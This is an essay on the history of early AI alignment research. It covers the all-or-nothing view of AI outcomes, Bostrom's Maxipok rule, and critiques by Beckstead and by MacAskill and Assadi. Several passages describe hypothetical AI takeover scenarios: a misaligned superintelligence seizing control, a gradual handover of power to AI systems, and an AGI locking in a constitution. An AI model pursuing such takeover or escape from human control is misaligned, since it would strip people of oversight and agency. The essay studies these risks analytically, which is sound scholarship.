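# How belief in all-or-nothing outcomes shaped early AI alignment research

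## What the all-or-nothing picture claims

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to act on the values people mean it to have. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be one person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Before about 2015, very few people worked on the problem. Many of them held the all-or-nothing picture, which means they expected advanced AI to bring either a future close to the best possible or one with almost nothing of value, and gave little probability to anything in between.

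If only two outcomes are possible, research that makes the bad one less likely is very valuable, and research on improving a middling outcome has little value because no such outcome will occur. The historical question is whether early researchers reasoned this way, and whether this reasoning shaped their agendas more than money, training or temperament did.

### A small field

The idea that AI has only two possible outcomes is older than alignment research. In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that handing technology over to machines would lead either to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled it. In 1965 he described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a still better one, and so on. Good added that people would never need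 to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Organised work began in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The institute at first planned to build advanced AI itself, in a form Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, meaning a self-improving system whose goals are reliably good for humanity. It later moved from trying to hasten advanced AI to studying its dangers, though Burden et al. could not determine when. Open Philanthropy, a funder that reviewed the institute's history, understood that it had spent several years mainly on writing, influencing intellectuals and co-hosting a conference called the Singularity Summit. The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained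 that it had sold the Summit to Singularity University and wanted to avoid confusion between the two names. The new name also suited a move towards technical research.

The other centre was in Oxford, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005. Sandberg (2024) recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it began with three salaried researchers besides its director and gave much of its early attention to the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the subject to a wide public. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, in 2011 and 2012. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its website.

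FHI also started the group blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006. Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily, and the economist Robin Hanson argued against him that an intelligence explosion would be more gradual than he expected. The discussion forum LessWrong grew out of the blog. Other organizations followed towards the end of the period. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* dates the founding of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk to 2012, the Center on Long-Term Risk to 2013, and the Future of Life Institute and the research group AI Impacts to 2014.

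The early AI safety field was small. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), FHI and MIRI did almost all the AI safety work of 2014 and spent $1.75 million on it. Two years later, more than fifty organisations had programmes, and spending had reached perhaps $6.6 million. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that by 2025 the field employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces the field's intellectual roots to how Bostrom and Yudkowsky framed existential risk. When two institutes did most of the work, an assumption their founders shared could reach nearly everyone in the field. The founders' skills and tastes could spread the same way, so it is hard to separate their influence from that of the assumption.

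### Three claims in one

People usually state the all-or-nothing picture in one breath, but it contains three claims, and each needs its own argument.

The fragility claim is that a small error in an AI's goals can destroy nearly all the value of the future. Yudkowsky argued for it in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, compares it to dialling a telephone number, where getting nine out of ten digits right doesn't connect you to somebody 90% similar to your friend.

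The suddenness claim is that an AI system will go from modest to overwhelming ability so quickly that people get one attempt at setting its goals and cannot correct them afterwards.

The clustering claim is that possible futures are concentrated at two extremes of value. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call a strict version of this claim "Dichotomy". Under Dichotomy, the distribution of value across possible futures has two sharp peaks whatever we do.

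A toy example shows that each of the three claims can be true while the other two are false. In it, the best achievable future scores 100 and a worthless one scores 0.

Suppose first that fragility holds by itself. Over forty years, ten AI systems come to control equal shares of the world's resources, and any system with even slightly wrong goals produces nothing of value with its share. Three have the right goals and seven do not, so the future scores 30 out of 100. With different luck, it would have scored 60 or 10. The total can therefore land almost anywhere, even though small errors ruin individual shares. MacAskill and Assadi make the same point against Dichotomy, arguing that if groups with different values divide up the resources of space, the result may be any fraction of the best outcome.

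A takeover can also be sudden without its outcome being all-or-nothing. One system could take control of everything within a week, and people would have only one attempt at setting its goals because nobody could ever change them afterward. The loss could still be proportional to the error in those goals, so that goals that are 90% right would give a future that scores 90 out of 100, and goals that are half right would give one that scores 50.

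Clustering does not require the other two either. It could happen even if AI developed over two centuries and its makers repaired faults as they went. Civilisations that reached a modest standard of decency might keep improving until they scored close to 100, while those that fell short decayed and died out. MacAskill and Assadi, who doubt this idea, compare it to a planet's gravity, which either pulls a passing object into orbit or fails to hold it. Outcomes would also cluster under a moral theory that sets a low limit on how good things can be, because nearly every surviving civilisation would be close to that limit.

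Together, though, fragility and suddenness lead almost directly to clustering. If both hold, a single system controls everything, its goals are either right or slightly wrong, and slightly wrong goals produce almost nothing of value. This is probably the best argument for the all-or-nothing picture, and it fails if either premise is false.

The claim that change will be sudden has drawn stronger criticism. Burden et al. report two objections. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually precedes any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it, and AI Impacts found that abrupt jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. Burden et al. think the case for existential risk still holds, because researchers have since described plausible ways for gradual progress to end just as badly. They are right about the danger, but gradual progress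 weakens the all-or-nothing picture. It leaves time to catch moderately capable systems misbehaving and to change the next design, and it makes one system less likely to end up with everything.

One can also fear AI catastrophe without believing in fragility. The classic argument, as Burden et al. condense it, begins with the abrupt arrival of an AI able to dominate the world. Almost any goal would give such an AI reason to gather resources without limit, so almost any goal leads to catastrophe unless its designers take great care. This argument does not depend on small errors, and it applies equally to an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, which is nowhere near human values. It does depend on a step from most possible goals to the goals an AI is likely to have. Ben Garfinkel, another researcher, objected to this step with an analogy. Most combinations of open and closed windows on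 an aeroplane include an open one, but nobody concludes that aeroplanes will fly with their windows open, since designers select hard against it.

The essay *No Easy Eutopia* argues that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of futures, which is close to the fragility claim. Its argument does not depend on a sudden AI transition.

### Worthless futures and dead people

Casual versions of the picture replace "worthless" with "dead". *Value is Fragile* makes a claim about the worth of what is left after a failure, and does not predict when anyone will die. Yudkowsky calls the failed future "dull" and "pointless". In one example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition replays one excellent experience forever. The essay also allows for a good future with nobody recognisably human in it. Yudkowsky counts a galactic civilisation of strange beings, trading goods we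 could not imagine, as things going right, so long as the beings' values descend from ours.

Bostrom's term "existential catastrophe" is equally broad, covering both extinction and the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. MacAskill and Assadi give an example in which the species survives the catastrophe. A misaligned superintelligence takes over and creates a future of nearly zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* as we have conserved giant pandas.

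For Bostrom, success meant passing a threshold. His rule for setting priorities, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He also suggested that many civilisations that were merely good enough would approach the best course over time. Yudkowsky asked for more, a "detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals, but granted that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". A team that only needs to clear a threshold doesn't have to get every human value right before it switches the machine on, as a team that needs perfection would. It can settle for goals, or a procedure for revising goals, from which things will go on improving.

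"Perfect success or instant death" is therefore a later simplification. Lovre's undated essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* presents it as the standard story on LessWrong. In this story, an incredibly powerful AI arrives fairly soon. If nobody has solved alignment and applied the solution, all humans die immediately, and if somebody has, the result is roughly utopia. A person's view of the future then reduces to two numbers, the probability of the bad ending and the time remaining. Lovre calls the story "extremely simplified" and attributes it to the community's "memetic residue" rather than to any particular thinker. The essay is decent evidence of what circulated among readers, but not of what Bostrom or Yudkowsky held. Scholars have made part of the same simplification. Burden et al. write that "even slightly misaligned, sufficiently powerful systems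 would be fatal for humanity", which merges the claim that alignment is fragile with the claim that failure means extinction.

### What lies between the extremes

If the picture drew attention away from anything, it was from matters of degree. Three of these need definitions.

An AI is partially misaligned when its goals or conduct are right in some respects or degrees and wrong in others. Suppose a city trains a policing system to reduce reported crimes. The system may prevent many burglaries and also discourage victims from reporting the rest.

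Value drift occurs when an AI, a population or a civilisation moves away from its original values over time. For example, a group of settlements might all start out prizing leisure and art. If those that care a little less for either grow faster and found more settlements, then after enough generations hardly anyone would value leisure or art. The loss would be gradual, and no one would have chosen it.

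An intermediate world is neither saved nor destroyed. Burden et al. summarise a scenario from Christiano in which companies and governments hand more and more work to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as wealth on paper. Humans may well survive, but they lose most of their control, and there is no discrete point at which the loss becomes irreversible. Such a world could be worth a good deal or almost nothing, depending on what the machines go on to do with it. A forecast with only two categories, "doom" and "utopia", leaves out this range of outcomes.

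### Telling influence from coincidence

A fair test of whether belief in the all-or-nothing picture shaped a priority has three conditions: people gave the belief as a reason at the time, people who rejected it chose differently, and other reasons do not suffice to explain the choice. Early researchers held the picture and also neglected these matters, but that does not prove that the belief caused the neglect.

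The first condition guards against hindsight, since it is easy to attribute decisions to a doctrine when people made them for other reasons. The second requires dissenters who faced a similar choice. Lovre is a small example. Lovre expects a future of compromise among many parties, with slower progress and AIs that are willing to trade, and recommends work on AI advisers that do not flatter, on beauty and variety in what AIs produce, and on the welfare of AIs themselves. Few people who expected utopia or death would start with that work. But one essay is weak evidence, and dissenters may differ from believers in many other ways.

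The third condition is the hardest to meet, as FHI's early years show. Members had discussed existential risk from AI for years before it became a core part of the institute's research, and Sandberg explains the delay mostly in terms of funding. The institute's first major project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement, and its members sometimes had to work on less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". The same caution applies to MIRI. According to AI Impacts, its 2014 research agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning. Somebody who expected a single attempt at a sudden transition might well prefer theory to experiments on existing systems, but a mathematician with no view on the matter might too. The breakthrough that made deep learning popular was also only two years old at the time.

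## Bostrom's rule for choosing priorities and the case against it

Bostrom introduced maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, in *Existential Risks* (2002). The paper sorts the many ways the future could go wrong into four classes, only one of which requires extinction.

A "bang" is extinction in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but never develop into posthumans, successors with much greater abilities than ours. In a "shriek", posthumans emerge, but their world contains only an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value, or keeps them only to a minuscule degree.

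AI appears in more than one class. A badly programmed superintelligence, a machine with an enormous intellectual advantage over people, could cause a bang. For example, someone might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. It could also take over and cause a shriek, a world built to its faulty goals. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence might also cause a shriek by imposing its own peculiar values.

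Bostrom's list included value drift from the start, as the main "whimper". Minds running on computers could copy themselves almost instantly, so selection among them would work much faster than among people. Some would spend resources on activities with no productive use, which Bostrom calls hobbies, and minds without hobbies would outgrow them. If property rights held almost perfectly across space, the hobbyists would keep what they had but own a shrinking share of the total. Otherwise they would probably die out. The only remedy Bostrom could see was to handicap the minds without hobbies everywhere at once, for example by taxing them. That would require a single highest decision-maker, a "singleton", which could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. He wrote that this drift "should be a weighty concern when formulating long-term strategy".

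A disaster is existential only if it destroys Earth-originating intelligent life or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "drastically" matters most for what came later. A future that achieves 60% of what was possible has lost an immense amount but probably falls into none of the four classes.

### From four classes to one probability

Bostrom introduces Maxipok near the end of the same paper. The rule favours the action with the highest probability of avoiding every existential disaster, calculated as one minus the summed probabilities of those disasters. This calculation leaves out differences of degree. A shriek that realises 5% of humanity's potential counts the same as extinction, and a future that realises 60% counts the same as one that realises 95%.

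Bostrom called this "at best" a rule of thumb, meant mainly to keep altruists from spending their effort on "feel-good projects". He also described it as a kind of satisficing rule, which aims for good enough, and distinguished it from choosing the action with the best worst case. Since nobody can rule out extinction altogether, he joked, under that policy we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

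Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting so much weight on this one probability is now called the astronomical waste argument. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every second of delay in settling them loses more than ten trillion possible lives. Never settling them would lose vastly more, because galaxies last for billions of years and our choices could change the date of settlement by decades at most. Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that for utilitarians who want the greatest total well-being, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes this line as the source of the view it argues against.

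This argument compares safety only with speed, so it leaves open whether someone could do as much good by making a surviving civilisation slightly better for billions of years.

Bostrom restated the rule with larger numbers in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). If Earth stays habitable for another billion years with a billion people on it at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length could still follow. Cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. The four classes became human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches the limits of technology in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", for instance because unconscious machines have replaced people and nobody is there to enjoy the wealth. Bostrom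 remarked that most discussion of existential risk so far had dealt only with extinction, so the focus had already begun to narrow from worthless futures in general to human extinction.

Parts of the 2013 paper fit badly with the all-or-nothing picture. Bostrom noted that small inefficiencies add up over an astronomically long future, so a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting for a "slightly more efficient" use of humanity's potential, which treats good outcomes as a matter of degree. One of his arguments for aiming at a threshold also does not depend on outcomes falling into two clusters. We may be badly confused about what is valuable, he argued, so the best plan is to reach a state with more knowledge, better coordination and uncorrupted values, and let the people there work out the rest. However, he set aside subsequent ruination, in which a good start later goes bad, because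 all we can do about it now is get the start right.

### Beckstead's objection

Nick Beckstead, a philosopher completing a doctorate at Rutgers University, identified the gap in Bostrom's reasoning in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He distinguished three benefits of a good deed: it helps people now, it may speed up development, and it may change the path along which civilisation develops, which he called a trajectory change. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but there are smaller ones. For example, the men who wrote the US Constitution could easily have produced a different document, and the one they wrote is now hard to alter.

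Beckstead accepted that the future is astronomically valuable and that our actions can reduce existential risk by more than a trivial amount. He denied that these premises make existential risk the top priority. Bostrom had argued that preventing catastrophe does more good than immediate help or faster development, but he had no comparable argument against other trajectory changes. The size of a problem is only weak evidence about where effort does the most good, since that also depends on how hard the problem is and how many people already work on it. Extinction would obviously be worse than a future one-millionth less good than it might have been, but working to prevent it is not necessarily the better use of effort. Beckstead proposed to keep Bostrom's argument but replace "reduce existential risk" with "improve the trajectory". He defended this wider version at book length in *On the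 Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013).

People can list specific existential risks and plan against each, but small improvements in trajectory are hard to foresee. Beckstead therefore thought the wider view favoured broad efforts such as better education, science and political systems, though he did not consider the matter settled.

He had sent Bostrom the argument in advance, and he printed the e-mailed reply beneath his post of 27 May 2013. Bostrom first warned that one can always make a principle safer by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best" and "perfect sterility". He then wrote that the concept of existential risk, on which Maxipok depends, is most useful if likely scenarios fall "relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If many plausible scenarios vary continuously in value, one needs a more complicated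 calculation. He expected a sharp division because extinction is "quite dichotomous" and because many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best course in time.

In the same message, Bostrom granted that global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and that the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them. So in 2013 he thought the rule's usefulness depended on outcomes falling into two categories, and that they might do so only partly. Beckstead replied that without high confidence that surviving civilisations would converge, the astronomical waste argument could not by itself justify prioritising existential risk over other trajectory changes.

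### The arithmetic of Dichotomy

Thirteen years later, MacAskill and Assadi turned Bostrom's condition into their definition of Dichotomy. They measure the difference that intelligent life of human origin makes to the value of the universe. Under Dichotomy, the likely values of that difference cluster around two peaks, one near zero and the other at some high value, and no action can move outcomes into the space between. The condition that no action can do this makes Dichotomy a much stronger claim than a forecast. Even if the future looks two-peaked today, Dichotomy is false if people could bring about an outcome in between.

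To show what follows, they split the value of any action into two parts. Let *x* be the action and *b* a baseline in which one wastes the time or money. *Px* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one does *x*, and *Kx* is the expected value of the future if one does *x* and no catastrophe happens. *Pb* and *Kb* are the same quantities for the baseline. With the value of a catastrophe set at zero, doing *x* is worth *PxKx* and the baseline is worth *PbKb*. The difference between them can be written as:

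impact of *x* = (*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*)

The first term is the existential impact, the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the trajectory impact, the gain from making a surviving future better. Under Maxipok, people consider only the first. MacAskill and Assadi therefore read it as the claim that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long term, an action close to the best overall is also close to the best on existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible impact might have to achieve 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. The claim follows from Dichotomy if we can change the probability of catastrophe by a meaningful amount and if differences within each cluster are small compared with the gap between the clusters. *Kx* then barely differs from *Kb*, so the second term is close to zero.

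Their test case is a choice about world government. Small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everybody. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. Call the value of the future without this government *K*. Then *Pb* is 0.99, *Px* is 1, and *Kx* is 0.95*K*:

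- existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × *K* = 0.01*K*
- trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95*K* − *K*) = −0.05*K*
- total: −0.04*K*

Followers of Maxipok would form the government and lose 4% of the value at stake, because they would ignore the 5% loss as too small to count as a drastic curtailment of humanity's potential.

The result depends on the numbers. If the government still reduces the value of the future by 5%, it becomes worth having once the risk it removes exceeds 5%. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. A government that removed all of a 25% risk would raise the expected value of the future from 0.75*K* to 0.95*K*, so Maxipok would give the right answer.

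The formula also implies that a historian cannot tell from early alignment researchers' priorities alone whether they believed in Dichotomy or were pessimistic about survival, because either belief can produce much the same agenda. The formula multiplies trajectory impact by *Px*, the chance of surviving to enjoy the improvement. Suppose a project would make the surviving future 10% better without changing the odds of survival. If those odds are 90%, the project is worth as much as nine extra percentage points of survival. If they are 10%, it is worth only one. Someone who expects catastrophe will therefore put survival first even if surviving futures vary smoothly from poor to excellent.

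### Three arguments for two clusters

Bostrom argued that good enough civilisations converge on the best one. MacAskill and Assadi take this to mean that any society able to reach, say, 1% of possible value will end up with 90%. Their counterexample is a society ruled by an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or might refuse to learn it for fear of being persuaded. The society could end up anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

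A better defence of the convergence view comes from economics. Suppose a person's satisfaction is *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is what they spend on themselves and *y* is what they spend on moral causes. The function *f* flattens out, since a tenth house adds less than the first, while *g* rises in a straight line. Beyond some level of wealth, every further unit adds more satisfaction when spent on moral causes. People with cosmic wealth would then spend almost all of it on moral causes, even if they cared about morality only a little.

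But selfish people can also value each extra unit of resources as much as the last. Someone might want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps. If many people each want to be the richest person alive, their combined demand for wealth has no limit, although each would be content with being the richest. People may also spend on the wrong morality, and fill the universe with temples to a favoured god. This reply seems right, because the economic argument shows where the money would go if people had certain tastes, but Dichotomy depends on those tastes being correct.

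Another defence holds that value has an upper limit. Let *V* be the value of an outcome and *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on the well-being of each individual in it. A bounded view holds that *V* = *f*(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + …), where *f* always rises but never passes a fixed limit. If the limit is low, almost any decent surviving civilisation comes close to it. This view has some intuitive support. Few of us would give up a future in which a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy, on a restored Earth or beyond it, for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

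However, the ceiling on value has to fall in a narrow range, low enough for most futures to approach it but high enough that the present world has not already done so. The view also makes the value of acting today depend on how well distant aliens or ancient societies fared, because their well-being counts toward the same total. The worst difficulty is that badness has no matching floor, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. About 10²² star systems are within reach, and the worst use of them would lie more than 10²² times as far below zero as the ceiling lies above it. If the chance of that outcome were greater than one in 10²², human survival would be bad in expectation, and the best policy might be to promote extinction, which Maxipok is meant to prevent.

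Bostrom could not have made much use of this defence in any case, because the astronomical waste argument relies on adding up enormous numbers of lives, and a low ceiling removes most of its force.

MacAskill had already criticised the wider family of "easy eutopia" views, which hold that a near-best future is fairly easy to reach. He did so in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay written with Fin Moorhouse that the research organisation Forethought published in August 2025 as part of a set called "Better Futures". MacAskill holds both that the best futures are hard to reach and that futures do not fall into two groups. These views are consistent because, even if few futures are near-best, the rest can differ greatly in value.

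The remaining argument, which is related to the fragility claim, is that the best use of matter and energy may yield vastly more value than nearly any other likely use. MacAskill and Assadi call the hypothetical product of that best use "valorium". Civilisation either makes valorium or does not, and if ordinary uses of resources yield less than a thousandth as much value, a future without it is nearly worthless by comparison.

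They first reject one argument for this belief, that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. It does not follow that the likely arrangements are worthless. Almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, yet General Motors produces working cars. Garfinkel made the same point about aeroplane windows.

The evidence on how extreme experiences can be is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said much the same of the moments before his epileptic seizures. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that extreme experiences are less intense than they might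 otherwise be. Most people whom MacAskill and Assadi asked would also refuse an even bet between death and an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. Humans may be a poor guide, because natural selection favored a capacity for terrible pain more than one for rapturous joy. MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which is fair, and this remains the most serious of the three arguments.

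### Divided resources and uncertainty

MacAskill and Assadi argue that even if valorium exists, its makers may control only part of the universe. They add that one person can also divide their resources among selfish ends, the right moral ends and mistaken ones. If better moral views had slightly more influence when space settlement begins, everything that follows would then be slightly more valuable, but this would not count as reducing existential risk.

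A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that division might support Dichotomy, because the good and bad among thousands of separate groups holding territory would average out. Most surviving futures would then have about the same total value, and people could affect only whether there was survival. This works if each group's values are independent of the others'. They probably would not be, because all the groups would descend from the culture that existed before settlement, and a change in that culture would move the average. The values of surviving futures would still cluster tightly, but around a level that depended on what people did before settlement, which Dichotomy rules out.

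The other general objection is that nobody knows enough to be confident in Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives Dichotomy an 80% chance and gives a 20% chance to a world in which the value of surviving futures varies smoothly. If survival is nearly certain and success is worth the same in both cases, a reform that would make the smooth world 5% better has an expected gain of about 1%, the same as cutting extinction risk by one percentage point. Ignoring the reform would make sense only to someone almost sure of Dichotomy.

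The qualification about success being worth the same matters because, if the best futures would be far better in the dichotomous world, that world could dominate the calculation even at low probability. MacAskill and Assadi concede this, and also that the valorium argument gets this boost on some ways of comparing value between moral theories. They answer that the reasoning has no stopping point. If a theory on which the best uses are a thousand times better deserves extra weight for its high stakes, then a theory with a factor of a hundred thousand deserves more, and one with a factor of ten billion more still, until the least credible theory determines the result. That is a good reason to distrust the method of comparison, but it does not show that stakes should be given no weight.

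### Lock-in

One could reject Dichotomy and still keep Maxipok by arguing that the effects of everything short of existential catastrophe fade over time. Empires fall and constitutions lapse, so perhaps today's reforms will make no difference in a million years. MacAskill and Assadi first point out that this argument supports a different rule: maximise the probability that civilisation of human origin survives. An AI that killed every human and built its own civilisation would satisfy that rule, so anyone who consistently accepted the argument would have no long-term reason to work on AI alignment.

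They then argue that some changes will last. They use "lock-in" to mean that civilisation enters, or starts towards, a state it is extremely unlikely to leave. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, and describe two ways it could happen. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the broad abilities of a human being, could enforce a constitution forever. Unlike a human enforcer, who ages and changes his mind, it could keep exact copies of itself in many places and check itself against the original. Alternatively, the first division of space might become permanent, because the distances between stars are so great that a small defender could hold off a much larger attacker.

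Earlier and more ordinary events could determine what gets locked in. A dictator who seizes power for ten years might use that time to secure twenty more, and acquire general AI before those run out. MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend delaying irreversible decisions, for instance through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space and major treaties that expire unless governments renew them. They also recommend spreading power among several countries and companies. They would replace existential risk as the organising idea with "grand challenges". These are events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%.

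Permanence is hard to show. One forum reader doubted that even a copied AI would stay the same, since a system that keeps learning may come to understand the concepts in its own constitution differently. But people who feared a sudden AI takeover could not consistently raise this objection, because their fear already assumed that a machine could hold bad goals indefinitely, and such a machine could hold mediocre goals indefinitely too.

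### A weaker Dichotomy

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a former supporter of the rule, gave the best reply so far. In a comment on the paper's forum summary, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he objected that the paper had replaced Bostrom's claim with a much stronger one. He argued that no rule of thumb is right every time, so a single counterexample such as the world government cannot refute it. It should instead be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might realistically have followed. Before giving up the rule, he wanted both proof that better projects exist and practical guidance for finding them.

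Cotton-Barratt also thought the strict form of Dichotomy was implausible, and guessed that Bostrom would not have endorsed it. He proposed a weaker form, in which most possible lock-ins that predictably affect the long term and lead away from the best outcomes would leave us in worlds less than 10% as good as those without the lock-in. These lock-ins would therefore be existential catastrophes themselves. He accepted exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

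This version is more believable, and it matches the hedged language of Bostrom's e-mail. But Cotton-Barratt said only that he felt intuitive sympathy for it, and he gave no evidence for the 10% figure. This version also changes what followers of Maxipok should do. If most bad lock-ins are existential catastrophes, they should try to prevent a bad constitution or a careless division of space as well as an AI takeover, and Maxipok would then support much of the work that MacAskill and Assadi recommend. In March 2025, in *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes*, Cotton-Barratt had already described the task as a race to put a good reflective process in charge of the future before a bad one takes over.

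A reader of *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's short version of the paper, objected on more practical grounds that nobody knows whether slowing AI down or pressing ahead would reduce existential risk, so the rule gives little help with the main choice it is supposed to settle. The same objection applies to trajectory changes, whose effects Beckstead had already called hard to predict.

### Who used the rule

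Maxipok turns the all-or-nothing picture into an instruction, but the evidence that it was the founding principle of early alignment research is weaker than you might expect for such a well-known rule.

People did believe in Bostrom's rule. In 2013 Beckstead knew of "a number of people" in effective altruism who cited Bostrom's argument as their main reason for putting existential risk first, and many of them thought the best donations must go to charities devoted to reducing that risk. In 2026 Forethought still described equating improving the long-term future with reducing existential risk as a popular view among longtermists, people who give great moral weight to the far future. But these are critics' accounts of donors and readers, and they do not show that any laboratory or funder chose a research project by applying the rule.

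Institutions followed the rule unevenly at best. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute three years after publishing the rule, but the institute began with human enhancement because that was where funding was available. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that he saw no obvious flaw in the astronomical waste argument and gave it some weight, but did not find it robust enough to play an overwhelming role in what he did.

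The rule also doesn't make AI the priority by itself. When Bostrom ranked the possible bangs by probability in 2002, he put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, behind nuclear war and the chance that we live in a simulation that somebody switches off. He thought it would be good to get superintelligence early, since it could help with the other dangers. In his e-mail to Beckstead, he added that Maxipok is neutral between direct and indirect ways of reducing risk. Someone could therefore follow it by working on asteroids or world peace.

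Maxipok is not a reason for neglecting value drift either, because Bostrom had listed the erosion of values as an existential risk in the paper that introduced the rule. The rule does leave out any failure that isn't drastic, including many cases of partial misalignment, such as an AI that serves people fairly well forever but never as well as it could have.

People who rejected the rule could still conclude that AI was a priority. Beckstead recommended thinking of AI as a source of long-term path dependence and lock-in rather than as a global catastrophic risk. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, answered Beckstead's post in similar terms, with a case for working on AI that did not depend on Maxipok. He called machine superintelligence a uniquely foreseeable source of stable trajectory change and argued that nearly all our influence on the far future must pass through it.

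Yudkowsky, who was at the centre of the field, is the clearest case of a researcher who did use the rule. In the comments under the same post, he wrote that as long as one project to reduce existential risk is good enough, people can ignore every other consideration and compare projects only by their effect on that risk. He said this was how he usually thought in practice. He thought that the main point of the astronomical waste argument still held, and that Maxipok also rested on features of the actual dangers that create thresholds, such as the finality of extinction and the speed at which an unfriendly AI might improve itself. Beckstead replied that other futures were also plausible, including decentralised ones in which smaller changes would matter more. Yudkowsky's own model of the future was "just a pass-fail test". To pass, somebody had to build a stable, self-improving AI able to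 work out for itself what is right, before anything happened that would permanently prevent it.

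## The fragility of value and the plan for Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's pass-fail test came from an argument about values he had been developing since 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design for a benevolent machine, he wrote that success could have "arbitrarily large" good consequences and failure equally large bad ones.

From the start, Yudkowsky ruled out safety measures that relied on an AI having limited intelligence or holding false beliefs. He thought they might work very well at first but would "fail utterly in the long term". He also thought AI might pass the human level very quickly, which would leave little time to replace a stopgap.

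Yudkowsky recommended that designers begin by imagining perfection, before they know which compromises they will have to make. In his example, two parties on an imaginary planet, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over whether people should drive on the right or the left. Both want fewer accidents, so a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, without its programmers needing to know the answer. He then extended the idea from facts to morals, writing that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. He presented this as an ideal, but warned readers against giving up on it too early.

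Three years later, Yudkowsky turned the ideal into a proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Designers of Friendly AI had to keep a goal intact while the AI rewrote itself, choose a good goal, and frame goals in a way that would not wipe out humanity by default. He thought the last problem was the hardest. An AI trained to make people smile, for instance, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A team that solved only two of the problems would still fail, and he compared such a team to a revolution that defeats the old government and then wreaks havoc because the new rulers aren't nice.

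Yudkowsky proposed basing the AI's goal on people's "volition", meaning what they would choose if they knew the facts. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, his volition is for box B. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and tells everyone that Steve is dangerous, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. The AI would extrapolate a Fred with less hatred, find that this Fred was horrified by the plan, and exclude the murder from his volition.

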